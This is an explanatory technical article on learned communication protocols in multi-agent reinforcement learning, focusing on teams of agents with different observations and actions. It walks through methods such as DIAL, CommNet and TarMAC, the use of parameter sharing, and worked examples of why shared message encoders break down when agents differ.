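# Learned communication between agents with different observations and actions

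## Teams whose members see and act differently

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that controls something, such as a robot, a vehicle or a video game character. When agents work as a team, they can also learn to send one another messages without a predefined code. A message is a short list of numbers or bits, and it has meaning only because one agent has learned to send it in certain situations and another has learned to act on it. Researchers call this learned pairing a protocol.

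Most studies in the field concern teams of identical agents, as Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. But many useful teams are mixed (also called "heterogeneous" or "composite"), meaning that their members differ in what they observe, what actions they can take, or both. For example, aerial drones and ground vehicles can watch for forest fires together. Agents with the same state, observation and action spaces form a class.

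### The Predator-Capture-Prey task

*Heterogeneous Graph Attention Networks for Learning Diverse Communication* (Seraj, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a small game that shows why such a team might need messages. It adds a second class of agent to an older game with identical hunters. A stationary target, the "prey", sits somewhere on a square grid. Scouts (the "predators") can see only a short distance and must find the target. Capturers have no sensors and know only their own position on the grid, but they must go to the target's cell and capture it there.

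A scout has five actions: up, down, left, right and stay. A capturer also has a sixth, capture, which it must choose while standing on the target. The team wins if every scout reaches the target and every capturer captures it within 80 steps. Each agent loses 0.05 points per step until its class has met its goal. In a later and larger study, *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination*, Seraj, Paleja and colleagues (2026) used three sizes of the game. The small game has a 5×5 grid, two scouts and one capturer, and each scout sees only its own cell. The medium game has a 10×10 grid, three scouts and two capturers. The large game has a 20×20 grid, six scouts and four capturers. Scouts in the medium and large games see a 3×3 patch.

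Reinforcement learning works by repeating such a game many times. At each time step an agent receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a reward. Its policy is the rule that leads from what it has observed to an action, or to a probability for each action. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of present and later rewards:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

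The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ignoring the discount, a scout that needs six steps collects −0.30 and one that needs twenty collects −1.00, so a higher return means a faster search. Some methods estimate the return that each action will bring, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s, and pick the action with the highest estimate. Others, called policy gradient methods, adjust the policy directly. In both cases, a neural network usually estimates the returns or chooses the actions.

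No agent in this game sees the whole grid, which researchers call partial observability. Memory is valuable here because a scout that forgets where it has been will search the same cells again. Amato (2024) notes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that policies based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies based on the whole history. In practice, the memory is usually a recurrent network, which carries a vector forward from one step to the next.

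Memory does not help the capturer much, since it has almost nothing to remember. Without help, it can only move across the grid and try to capture in each cell. A scout standing on the target can tell the capturer where it is. With messages, the small team in *Learning Efficient Diverse Communication for Cooperative Heterogeneous Teaming*, by Seraj, Wang and colleagues (2022), finished in 9.98 steps on average over 50 trials. The 2026 study reports about 20 steps for the same type of network without communication.

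Agents have a reason to communicate only when each sees just part of the situation, as Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) observed in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. If the capturer could see the full grid, it could work out its own part of the best joint plan and would learn nothing new from a scout's report.

### The formal setting

The standard model for a cooperative team of this kind is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the agents' actions. "Decentralised" means that each agent chooses its action from its own history alone. All agents receive one joint reward, which is what makes the problem cooperative. Seraj and colleagues adapt the model to mixed teams by giving each class i its own spaces, and write the result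 as a list of nine items:

⟨C, N, {S⁽ⁱ⁾}, {A⁽ⁱ⁾}, {Ω⁽ⁱ⁾}, {O⁽ⁱ⁾}, r, T, γ⟩

| Symbol | Meaning | In the small Predator-Capture-Prey game |
|---|---|---|
| C | the classes | scouts and capturers |
| N | the total number of agents | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| S⁽ⁱ⁾ | the states an agent of class i can be in | its own position, one of 25 cells |
| A⁽ⁱ⁾ | the actions of class i | five for a scout, six for a capturer |
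| Ω⁽ⁱ⁾ | the observations class i can receive | for a scout, the contents of its cell; for a capturer, nothing |
| O⁽ⁱ⁾ | the probability of each observation, given the true state | a scout sees the target if it shares the target's cell |
| r | the reward, shared by all agents | a small penalty for each step |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and joint action | agents move by one cell, the target stays put |
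| γ | the discount factor, at least 0 and below 1 | how much a later penalty counts |

The aim is to find one policy per class such that the team's expected discounted reward is as high as possible.

The shared reward is stricter than the game's original rules. Under the 2021 rules, a scout stops losing points once the scouts have met their own goal, even if the capturer is still searching. Its individual reward then gives it no reason to report what it has found. In the 2026 study, Seraj and colleagues trained HetNet, their network with separate message encoders and decoders for each class, on a single team reward. They trained four other methods with team rewards and with individual rewards. These methods did better with the team reward on the small grids and with individual rewards on the larger ones, perhaps because a single reward for ten agents is a poor measure of how well each one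 did.

The nine items do not include messages. In the usual way of adding them, described by Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025) in *Learning what to say and how precisely*, each agent computes a message from its observation before it acts. The other agents join this message to their own observations, so that a policy chooses an action given both an observation o and incoming messages m: π⁽ⁱ⁾(a | o, m).

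Exact solutions are feasible only for tiny cases. By Amato's count, an agent with |A| actions and |Ω| possible observations has |A| raised to the power |Ω|ᴴ deterministic policies over H steps. A scout with five actions that can observe only "target here" or "target not here" has 5¹⁰²⁴ policies over ten steps, and the team needs a good combination of policies across all its members. Learning methods therefore sample episodes and improve the policies gradually.

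### Training together, acting apart

One way to simplify the problem is to control the whole team as if it were a single agent. This requires fast, perfect communication at all times, and the number of joint actions grows rapidly, from 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 in the small game to more than 20 million in the large one. Alternatively, each agent can learn alone and treat its teammates as part of the environment. This is simpler, but the environment then seems to change as the teammates learn.

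Most current methods take a middle course called centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm may use any information, including the other agents' policies and the true state of the world. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own history. In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Amato says that nobody has formally defined the idea, and he counts training as centralised if it uses any information the agents will lack later. He adds that training usually runs in a simulator because it can supply that information.

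In Predator-Capture-Prey, the extra information available in training typically goes to a critic, a second network that estimates how much return the team can still expect. Training uses these estimates to adjust the policies according to whether an action turned out better or worse than usual. The critic can receive the target's location from the first step, even though the capturer's policy cannot. This is possible because the critic can be discarded after training. Agents can also train with an unrestricted communication channel even if the channel will be limited in use. This approach requires training the whole team at once, which Foerster and colleagues concede is not possible in every real problem.

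### Two ways of learning a message

Before 2016, most work on learning agents that communicate gave them a protocol designed by people, and the exceptions used very small tasks. Foerster and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, set out to have deep neural networks find the protocol themselves. The main obstacle they described is that a useful message earns a reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it. Otherwise, the sender learns to stop sending it. The sender and receiver therefore have to learn matching behavior at the same time, which random exploration seldom achieves.

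Their simpler method, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats the message as one more action. At each step the agent picks an action and a message for its teammates, and it learns an estimated return for each. Estimating these returns separately keeps the network small, because |A| actions and |M| possible messages need only |A| + |M| outputs, while rating every pair would need |A| × |M|. The scout on the target would try messages and keep those that the team's reward happened to follow.

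The other method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), uses the receiver's error to train the sender. Neural networks learn by computing a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the error. During centralised training, DIAL connects the sender's message output directly to the receiver's input and lets the message be a real number. The two networks then behave like one long network, and the gradient of the receiver's error flows back through the message into the sender. Training can therefore adjust the scout's messages to reduce the capturer's error, without the scout having to find better messages by chance.

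DIAL trains agents with real-valued messages, but in these experiments the channel they used after training carried only bits. During training, DIAL adds random noise to the message m and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. After training, the agent sends 1 if m is positive and 0 otherwise. The noise makes intermediate values unreliable, which pushes the networks towards two well-separated signals. Foerster and colleagues found the noise essential.

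A small calculation in the same paper shows why the gradient matters so much. Suppose the sender holds a random bit s₁, and the receiver holds a random bit s₂ and chooses an action a₂. The team earns (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a₂), so the receiver can earn +1 reliably only if it learns s₁. Until the receiver uses the message, every message earns +1 and −1 equally often, so the average reward is always zero and RIAL has no basis for choosing one message over another. DIAL's gradient depends on what the receiver saw and did in each round, so the updates do not cancel out.

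The experiments mostly support this. One was based on a riddle about prisoners. Agents enter a room one at a time and can leave a light switch on or off for the next visitor, and one of them must announce when all have been there. With three agents, both methods learned an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. With four, DIAL did best, and RIAL agents that each had their own network did no better than agents without a communication channel. In another task, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging four useful bits, just enough to tell ten digits apart. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, but RIAL failed to learn. Parameter sharing, in which all agents use one set of network weights, made learning faster and led to the best protocol in the digit games.

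Treating messages as actions suits digital channels, but agents learn slowly and often settle on poor policies. Training with differentiable messages works well but normally requires agents to exchange real numbers. Kapoor and colleagues extend a method from 2020 that combines the two approaches. The sender adds a random offset to its number, rounds the result and transmits an integer. The two agents' random number generators are synchronized, so the receiver knows the offset and subtracts it. The result equals the original number plus independent noise, and the gradient passes through the rounding step without bias.

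They tested it on a simple mixed team: a speaker that sees the goal on an 8×8 grid but cannot move, and a listener that moves but sees only its own position. The trained pair always reached the goal. The speaker used an average of 0.25 bits for the most common of the six goals and about 16 bits for the rarest. Its overall average was 4.75 bits, which is less than the 6 bits needed to number all 64 cells but more than the 3 bits needed to number the six goals that ever occur. In *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wittner (2026) compared 29 publications and concluded that the best design depends heavily on the problem.

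When several teammates send messages at once, the receiver has to combine them. A graph neural network treats agents as points and channels as links. It computes a new vector for each agent j from a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors, h′ⱼ = σ(Σₖ αⱼₖ W hₖ), where W is a learned matrix and σ is a simple non-linear function. Attention computes the weights αⱼₖ from the vectors and scales them to add up to one, so a capturer can learn to give more weight to the scout that has found the target than to the one still searching.

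### Five kinds of difference

Scouts and capturers differ in both sensors and actions. Hu and colleagues divide such differences more finely, according to the functions that make up the formal model. They call two agents different in a given respect if the corresponding function, or a space it uses, is not the same for both.

| Type of difference | Two agents differ if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | they have different observation spaces, or observe the same state differently | a scout senses its cell, a capturer senses nothing |
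| Response transition | they have different state spaces, or the same situation changes their own states differently | two robots with different top speeds |
| Effect transition | they have different state or action spaces, or the same action affects the rest of the world differently | only a capturer can capture the target |
| Objective | they have different reward functions | under the 2021 rules, scouts finish on arrival and capturers on capture |
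| Policy | they have different observation or action spaces, or choose differently given the same observation | two scouts that have learned to search different halves of the grid |

Differences in observation affect messages most directly, because they determine what a sender has to report and what a receiver can already see. Hu and colleagues regard communication as an extended form of observation, in which a message is processed information about the world that feeds into an agent's decision. On this view, unequal radios are also a difference in observation. Differences in action affect how receivers use a message. A scout that learns the target's position only has to go there, while a capturer must also know when to use its sixth action, so the two may need to extract different information from the same message.

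Differences in aim matter less here. Agents that share one reward have the same aim by definition. Where aims do differ, the difference affects which messages are useful for an agent to send or receive more than whether it can interpret them. Policy differences mostly result from learning, and Hu and colleagues trace them back to the other four types.

Even a slight difference in observation can change what a number means. In one of their test cases, four agents in two groups move to landmarks, and the groups receive their observations with the entries in different orders. Any network that passes on its third entry would then report one fact for the first group and another for the second. The definition counts this as a difference, but it would count a trivial one as well, so Hu and colleagues also measure the degree:

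dᵢⱼ = ∫ D[Fᵢ(·|x) ‖ Fⱼ(·|x)] p(x) dx

Here F is the function being compared, such as the one that turns states into observations. D measures how far apart the two agents' outputs are for an input x, and p(x) is how often x occurs. The measure correctly separated the two groups with reordered entries.

The results were less clear in StarCraft battles, where the army contains several types of unit. The measured distances often did not follow the unit types in the easier battles, but they did in the harder ones. A difference in capabilities may therefore matter little unless the task depends on it. The task in Predator-Capture-Prey always does, because one class of agent relies entirely on the other's sensors, so results from the game apply best to teams with a similarly strong dependence.

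## How one shared network sends and reads messages

Parameter sharing is the usual way to train a team of agents that communicate. Each agent runs a copy of the same network on its own observations and memory, so two agents can act differently at the same moment despite having identical weights. They also use identical weights to write and read messages.

### One round of messages

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced an early network of this kind, CommNet. For a team of J agents, it works in three stages:

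1. Each agent j passes its observation sⱼ through an encoder r. The result is a vector called the hidden state, hⱼ⁰ = r(sⱼ).
2. Each agent broadcasts its hidden state and receives the average of the other agents' hidden states. A module f combines this average with the agent's own hidden state to produce a new one. The agents can repeat the exchange several times before acting.
3. An output layer turns the final hidden state into a probability for each action, and the agent draws its action from these probabilities.

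All agents use the same weights in all three stages. The exchange follows two formulas:

hⱼⁱ⁺¹ = fⁱ(hⱼⁱ, cⱼⁱ)

cⱼⁱ⁺¹ = (1/(J−1)) Σ hₖⁱ⁺¹, summed over all agents k other than j

Here i counts the exchanges, and c is the incoming average, which starts at zero. In the simplest version, f is a single layer, f(h, c) = σ(Hh + Cc), where σ is a non-linear function. The matrix H processes the agent's own hidden state, and C is the decoder that turns the incoming average into something the agent can use.

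For example, three scouts might have the hidden states (1, 0.4), (0, 0.8) and (0, 0.2), where training has made the first entry mean "target in view". The second scout receives the average of the other two, (0.5, 0.3), and can infer that one of its teammates sees the target. The first scout receives (0, 0.5) and can infer that neither teammate does. Dividing by J−1, the number of teammates, keeps the messages on the same scale when agents join or leave. The average is also differentiable, so the receivers' errors can be used to train the senders, as in DIAL.

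Sukhbaatar and colleagues illustrated the method with a game in which five agents, drawn at random from 500, must each pull a different lever. Each agent sees only its own identifying number. The agents pulled an average of 94% of the levers when they could exchange messages, compared with 59% when they could not. In a version trained on correct answers, the hidden states were ordered by the agents' numbers, which suggests that the agents were exchanging those numbers.

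### Weighting messages by attention

An average gives every message the same weight. In a team of ten scouts, a 1 from the only scout that sees the target reaches each teammate as 1/9, or about 0.11. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, replaced the average with attention. Their agents split each message into a signature k, which indicates whom the message may concern, and a value v, which holds the content. Each receiver j computes a query q from its own hidden state and compares it with every signature:

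αⱼᵢ = exp(qⱼ·kᵢ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qⱼ·kₗ/√d)

cⱼ = Σᵢ αⱼᵢvᵢ

Here d is the length of a signature, which is 16 numbers in these experiments. Suppose a scout's query has a product of 12 with the signature of the scout that sees the target and 0 with the other nine signatures, including its own. Dividing by √16 gives 3 and 0, so the message from the scout that sees the target gets a weight of e³/(e³ + 9), or about 0.69.

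In one of the tasks, four agents search an image for different colours. When agent 2 passed over blue, agent 4, which was looking for blue, began giving agent 2's messages a high weight and later reached the blue area. Das and colleagues think the signature probably encoded the colour and the value contained the coordinates. They also let agents exchange messages twice before acting, so that a reply can affect the same decision. *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a later refinement of the weighting, G2ANet, which first decides whether two agents should communicate and then weights the messages that remain.

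Attention changes how much each message counts, but all agents still use the same encoder to write messages and the same decoder to read their weighted sum. Das and colleagues shared all network weights because their agents were symmetric, and found that this sped up learning considerably.

### Why sharing helps similar agents

Sharing a network makes it easier for agents to learn to read each other's messages. If ten agents have separate networks, each can develop its own code, and the receiver has to learn the sender's code in each of 90 sender-receiver pairs. With shared weights, all agents use one code from the start. The code means nothing at first, but agents in the same situation send the same message, so whatever the network learns about reading one teammate applies to all of them.

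The results of Foerster and colleagues fit this explanation. In the prisoner riddle with four agents, each agent has 4⁸⁸⁵⁷² possible policies. RIAL agents with separate networks gained nothing from the channel in this task. DIAL agents with separate networks did about as well as RIAL agents that shared a network, and DIAL agents that shared a network did best.

In one of the digit games, each agent sees a red or green digit and can send a single bit. It can use the bit to report the digit's colour or whether the digit is odd or even, and reporting odd or even is worth twice as much. The two agents therefore have to agree on which property the bit describes and on what 0 and 1 stand for. Sharing weights makes this easier. All the agents in these experiments had the same kinds of observation and action, so the results do not show that sharing helps when agents differ in what they observe and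 do.

A shared network also learns from every agent's experience, so an episode with ten agents gives it ten histories to learn from, while each separate network would get one. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) compared nine algorithms with and without sharing. Sharing raised the average return in every environment except some simple matrix games. The overall averages did not differ significantly, but the gains were large in tasks where rewards were rare.

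The differences were larger in StarCraft battles. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that agents with a shared network won 90.6% of battles on a hard map called MMM2, compared with 13.0% for agents with separate networks. The army on this map has several types of unit, including an aircraft that heals allies instead of attacking. One network can therefore control different types of unit well, at least when the units do not have to learn a communication protocol.

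A third advantage is symmetry. In CommNet, swapping the observations of two agents swaps their outputs and changes nothing else, because every agent applies the same H to its own state and the same C to the average of the other agents' states. The network therefore does not have to learn separately that a target seen by agent 1 is as useful as one seen by agent 2.

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, proved that under certain conditions a team loses nothing by sharing one policy:

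- All agents have the same actions, and the state of the world divides into one part per agent, with the same possible values for each.
- Reordering the agents does not change how the world works, and it reorders their rewards in the same way.
- Each agent observes the whole state from its own point of view, and reordering the agents reorders these views.

For example, a team may have to cover several landmarks, with each agent seeing the positions of all the others relative to itself. The third condition limits how far the proof applies to communication, since agents that see everything have no reason to send messages.

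Chen and colleagues also discuss a game by Kuba and colleagues that violates this condition. Each of N agents chooses 0 or 1, and the team succeeds only if everyone in the first half chooses one number and everyone in the second half chooses the other. Agents with separate policies can succeed every time, but a shared policy gives every agent the same probabilities because they all receive the same input. The team then does best when each agent chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, which succeeds with probability 1/2ᴺ⁻¹, or 1 in 512 for ten agents.

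### Fitting one network to different agents

A neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so agents with different numbers of observation entries or actions cannot directly share one. The standard solution has three parts. Padding fills the unused observation entries with zeros. Masking excludes the outputs for actions that an agent does not have. An agent indicator is an extra input that identifies the agent or its class, usually as a list of zeros with a single 1.

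Suppose a scout in Predator-Capture-Prey receives nine numbers for the cells around it and two for its position, while a capturer receives only its position.

| | Scout | Capturer | Shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation entries | 11 | 2, plus 9 zeros | 11 |
| Class indicator | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Total inputs | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Actions | 5, with the sixth masked | 6 | 6 |

The indicator is necessary because without it, a capturer would have the same input as a scout in the same place that sees nine empty cells, even though the capturer has no information about those cells.

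Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this method can in principle represent any set of policies. If no two agents can ever receive the same observation, an observation reveals which agent is acting, and one large policy can contain all the individual ones as separate cases. Adding the agent's number i to its observation ω guarantees this in any game:

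π((ω, i), a) = πᵢ(ω, a) if agent i has action a, and 0 otherwise

If each πᵢ is the best policy for its agent, the combined policy is the best for all of them. The proof allows the agents to have different observations, actions and even rewards.

Terry and colleagues let the network have either one output for every action that any agent has, or only as many outputs as the agent with the most actions needs. Both options give six outputs in the example, because capturers have all the scouts' actions. If the two classes had no actions in common, the first option would need 5 + 6 = 11 outputs. The second would still need only 6, but the same output would stand for different actions in a scout and a capturer.

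They describe the result as a proof of "convergence to optimal policies", but it shows only that a suitable shared policy exists, not that a network of practical size can represent it or that training will find it. Their experiments covered five video games. Only Prospector, in which prospectors and bankers collect and deposit gold, needed padding for both observations and actions. Among the ten best training configurations for this game, the average reward ranged from 2.4 to 40.1. The three with the highest rewards all marked the agent's type with an extra image layer that was entirely black or white. Agents can learn with this method, but the results depend heavily on how the agent's type is indicated. They did not compare the method with separate networks.

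Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, made such a comparison in two simple games. One rewards agents for choosing the same action and the other for choosing different actions. With 16 agents, the average rewards were:

| | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared network with indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action rewarded | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Different actions rewarded | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

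The indicator let agents behave differently, but they did not learn to do so well. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to updates for one agent undoing those for another. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) likewise note in *Prism* that agents with fully shared networks often end up behaving alike.

Researchers still use all three parts of the method. In earlier work, Meneghetti and Bianchi gave each class of StarCraft unit its own encoder and action network. In *Specializing Communication in Heterogeneous Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning using Agent Class Information* (2021), they switched to shared ones with padding and found that training was faster. Their agents ignore the values of unavailable actions when choosing an action, and the training error excludes those values too. Foerster and colleagues convert the agent's number into a learned vector of 128 numbers and add it to the vectors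 computed from the observation, the message and the last action. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attaches the indicator to each agent's observations so that the agents can take on different roles.

One drawback of padding is that it wastes space. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) describes padding all StarCraft maps to the size of the largest, which has 30 enemies. Its agents have six basic actions and one attack for each enemy, so the network needs 36 outputs, 27 of which are unused in a battle against three enemies. Padding can also fill the places of agents that are no longer there. According to *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this padding commonly made up 90% of the data in the last quarter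 of a game in which many agents die early, so the organisers' starting code left it out.

*Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) notes that giving each agent its own indicator makes training much more stable but ties the network to the number of agents in the training team. Using one indicator per class avoids this limit as long as no new class appears. Some researchers share weights only within a class. For instance, *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) used one policy for all drones and another for all observers because the two classes had different observations and actions.

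### One token per object

Padding requires a fixed list of everything an agent might observe. An encoder that accepts observations of any length is more flexible. For teams of vehicles with different sensors, *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Environment Mapping* (2020) used one that always returned a vector of the same length.

*Learning Communication Skills in Multi-Task Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2025) applies the idea to messages. Its method, Multi-task Communication Skills (MCS), divides an observation into tokens, one for each object. Every token lists the same features, such as distance, health and type, in the same order. In one game, an agent observes 16 tokens with 17 features each. The encoder is a transformer, a network that uses attention to update each token based on the others. The size of its weight matrices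 depends on the number of features but not on the number of tokens, so the same encoder can process observations with different numbers of objects.

The encoder averages the updated tokens and reduces the result to a message of ten numbers. The network then scores how important each message is to each receiver, drops messages that score below a threshold, and scales the others by their scores. A recurrent network reads the remaining messages in sequence and averages its states, so the result can depend on the order of the senders, unlike CommNet's average. The receiver uses this combined message as a query over its own tokens, so the message influences which objects the receiver takes into account.

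During training, another network learns to predict the senders' actions from their messages. The encoder learns to make this prediction easier, so each message also indicates what its sender is about to do. The agents do not need this prediction network after training.

Zhu and colleagues trained one network on several tasks at once in three environments: AliceBob, StarCraft and a football simulator. In AliceBob, an agent can collect a diamond only while a teammate stands on a button of the same colour. They compared MCS with two methods that don't use messages: DT2GS, which uses tokens, and RIT, which uses padding. The table shows the average percentage of games won.

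| Tasks | MCS | DT2GS | RIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AliceBob, two agents | 98 | 4 | 100 |
| AliceBob, three agents | 99 | 52 | 83 |
| StarCraft, marines only | 69 | 69 | 22 |
| StarCraft, stalkers and zealots | 92 | 55 | 43 |
| Football | 79 | 66 | 5 |

One encoder with tokens can evidently handle tasks with different numbers of agents, objects and actions. It is less clear how much the messages contributed, because DT2GS differs from MCS in other ways too. When Zhu and colleagues removed the threshold, the prediction network or both from MCS, it learned more slowly or won less often, but they did not test it without messages. Two other methods with messages, each trained on one task at a time, won almost no games in AliceBob or StarCraft. Methods without messages won many of the same games, so those two probably failed because of how they were trained.

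Tokens solve the problem of different numbers of objects, but every object still needs the same list of features. The list had 17 features in AliceBob, 16 in StarCraft and 43 in football, where Zhu and colleagues had to group the data by hand into four tokens for the positions and directions of the two teams. A heat camera and a laser scanner produce different features, so each would need its own processing before a shared encoder could use its data. The features must also mean the same thing for every agent. If one robot measures distance from itself and another from a fixed point, the same distance value means different things in their tokens. Tokens also don't solve the problem of different actions, which the prediction network in MCS still pads with zeros.

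In these tests, observations and actions varied mainly from one task to another. Stalkers and zealots are different types of unit, but they observe the same 16 features. A capturer in Predator-Capture-Prey would be a harder case because it observes only its own position and so has a single token. Attention weights add to 1, so by the published formula this token would get a weight of 1 whatever the message contained. The scouts' messages could then not affect the capturer's actions.

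## Why shared messaging breaks down when agents differ

Padding, indicators and tokens let different agents use the same network, but the agents' messages can still have conflicting meanings, even when all observations have the same length and format.

### Two sensors with opposite signs

A target's position x on a line is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. Agents A and B can sense the target and send messages about it to a third agent that cannot sense it. A's sensor returns x, while B's faces the other way and returns −x. Hu and colleagues would count this as a difference in observation, although both senders receive one number from the same range and their observations need no padding.

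Both senders use the same linear encoder, which multiplies an observation o by a weight w to produce the message m = w·o. A therefore sends wx and B sends −wx. As in CommNet, the receiver gets the average:

(wx − wx)/2 = 0

The receiver gets 0 for every x and every w, so it can do no better than guess the middle of the line. Its mean squared error is the variance of x, which is 1/3, the same as with no channel. With separate weights, +1 for A and −1 for B, both agents send x and the error is 0.

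Training cannot rescue the shared weight. Suppose it scores each message separately by its squared distance from x. The average errors are

L_A = (1 − w)²/3 and L_B = (1 + w)²/3

At w = 0, the gradient of A's error is −2/3 and that of B's is +2/3. A's experience pushes w up and B's pushes it down equally, so w stays at 0. At w = 0.5, the gradients are −1/3 and +1, which together push w back towards 0. The best shared weight is therefore 0, which amounts to sending nothing. If the error is computed from the average of the two messages instead, the gradients at w = 0 are −1/3 and +1/3, which also cancel.

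A more complex encoder does not help by itself. Let f be any function that turns an observation into a message. When the target is at x, the senders transmit f(x) and f(−x), and when it is at −x, they transmit the same two messages in swapped order. The average is the same in both cases, so the receiver may learn how far the target is from the middle but not which side it is on. Its best guess is still 0, and its error is still 1/3.

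The encoder lacks information about which agent's observation it is encoding. An agent indicator supplies this, but a linear encoder cannot make good use of it. *Feature-wise transformations*, an article on feeding side information into networks, explains that attaching extra inputs to a linear layer has the same effect as adding a number that depends on those inputs. The messages therefore become wx + b₁ and −wx + b₂, and their average is the constant (b₁ + b₂)/2. The indicator shifts the messages but cannot flip the sign of one of them, because that would require multiplying the observation by something that depends on the indicator.

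A nonlinear network can get the same result indirectly. Let c be +1 for A and −1 for B, and let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. An encoder with two hidden units can then compute

m = ReLU(o + c) + ReLU(−o − c) − 1

For A this equals o, and for B it equals −o, so both send x. This solution switches hidden units on and off, and it works only for observations between −1 and 1. If A's sensor returned −3, the message would be 1. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) studies the same problem in single agents whose controls can reverse direction. Ordinary networks of this type usually must divide the possible inputs into many small regions to represent a change of sign, whereas a network whose weights depend on the context can multiply directly.

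A shared network with an indicator can therefore represent the right protocol, in line with the proof by Terry and colleagues. But sharing makes the protocol harder to learn, because training has to find weights that make the hidden units work together, while separate encoders would need only two numbers with opposite signs.

### Four failures

The example mixes several problems that can also occur separately and that need different remedies.

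**Ambiguous meaning.** Suppose w is 1 and the receiver gets one message at a time, from A or B at random. A message of 0.5 means that the target is at 0.5 if A sent it and at −0.5 if B did. A receiver that does not know the sender should again guess 0, even though no messages have been averaged and so none have cancelled. Telling the receiver who sent each message solves the problem, because it can then flip the sign of B's messages.

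Differences in perception can make messages harder to interpret even when agents do not share a network. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026), pairs of agents learned to describe images to each other in short sequences of tokens. As the agents' image encoders became less alike, communication got worse on every measure that compared the two agents, though results remained better than for pairs that did not communicate. A moderately mismatched pair formed 39% fewer shared sequences than a matched pair. The sequences also tended to follow one agent's visual categories more than the other's, and this bias grew with the mismatch.

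**Cancellation in aggregation.** Messages can also be clear individually and lose their content when the receiver combines them. With p senders like A and q senders like B, the average message is

wx·(p − q)/(p + q)

The average message is always zero only when the two groups of senders are equally large. With three senders like A and one like B, the receiver gets wx/2 and can learn to double it, but this solution depends on who is in the team. If two of the A-type senders drop out, the average becomes 0. With one A-type sender and three B-type senders, it becomes −wx/2, and the same receiver would place the target on the wrong side. A receiver that knows who sent the messages can correct for this by rescaling the average, but rescaling can't recover x when the groups are equally large. Attention can help then, because unequal weights leave part of x in the sum, but only if the weights reflect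 which type of agent is sending.

*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) compared two message formats, each with two ways of combining messages. Averaging messages weakened their content but didn't completely cancel it. Most of the improvement came from the message format rather than the method of combining messages.

**Conflicting gradients.** This problem arises during training, before there is a settled code to misread. It can also occur when the agent types are unequal in number. With three senders like A and one like B, and each message scored separately, the best shared weight is 1/2, which favors the A-type majority. The A-type agents' messages then have an average error of 1/12. The B-type agent's messages have an average error of 3/4, more than twice the 1/3 that a receiver would get by ignoring them.

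**Receivers that need different content.** A sender may know two independent facts, x and y, each uniform on [−1, 1]. A ground vehicle needs x and a drone needs y. If the sender broadcasts a single number, m = ax + by, the best linear decoders have these errors:

| Receiver | Error |
|---|---|
| Ground vehicle, which needs x | b²/(3(a² + b²)) |
| Drone, which needs y | a²/(3(a² + b²)) |

The two errors always add up to 1/3, so a message that lowers one receiver's error raises the other's. Giving each class of sender its own encoder does not change this, because there is only one sender. A message with two numbers would solve the problem, and so would sending x to the vehicle and y to the drone. This failure therefore matters most when the channel is narrow. In the recent version of HetNet by Seraj and colleagues, the encoding depends on the receiver's class as well as the sender's.

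### Measuring gradient conflict

Tessera and colleagues measured how much agents interfere with one another in a shared network. They computed the gradient of each agent's error with respect to the shared weights and compared the gradients' directions:

cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) = gᵢ·gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖)

A value of 1 means two agents push the weights in the same direction, and −1 means they push in opposite directions, as A and B do at w = 0. A value of 0 means the gradients are at right angles, so a small step that helps one agent neither helps nor harms the other.

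The measurements come from the game that rewards agents for choosing different actions. If k agents choose the same action, each earns 1/k, so an agent earns 1 for an action nobody else chose. In each round, every agent sees the whole team's actions from the previous round. All agents therefore have the same observation but need to act differently, much as agents A and B need different messages when their sensors return the same number.

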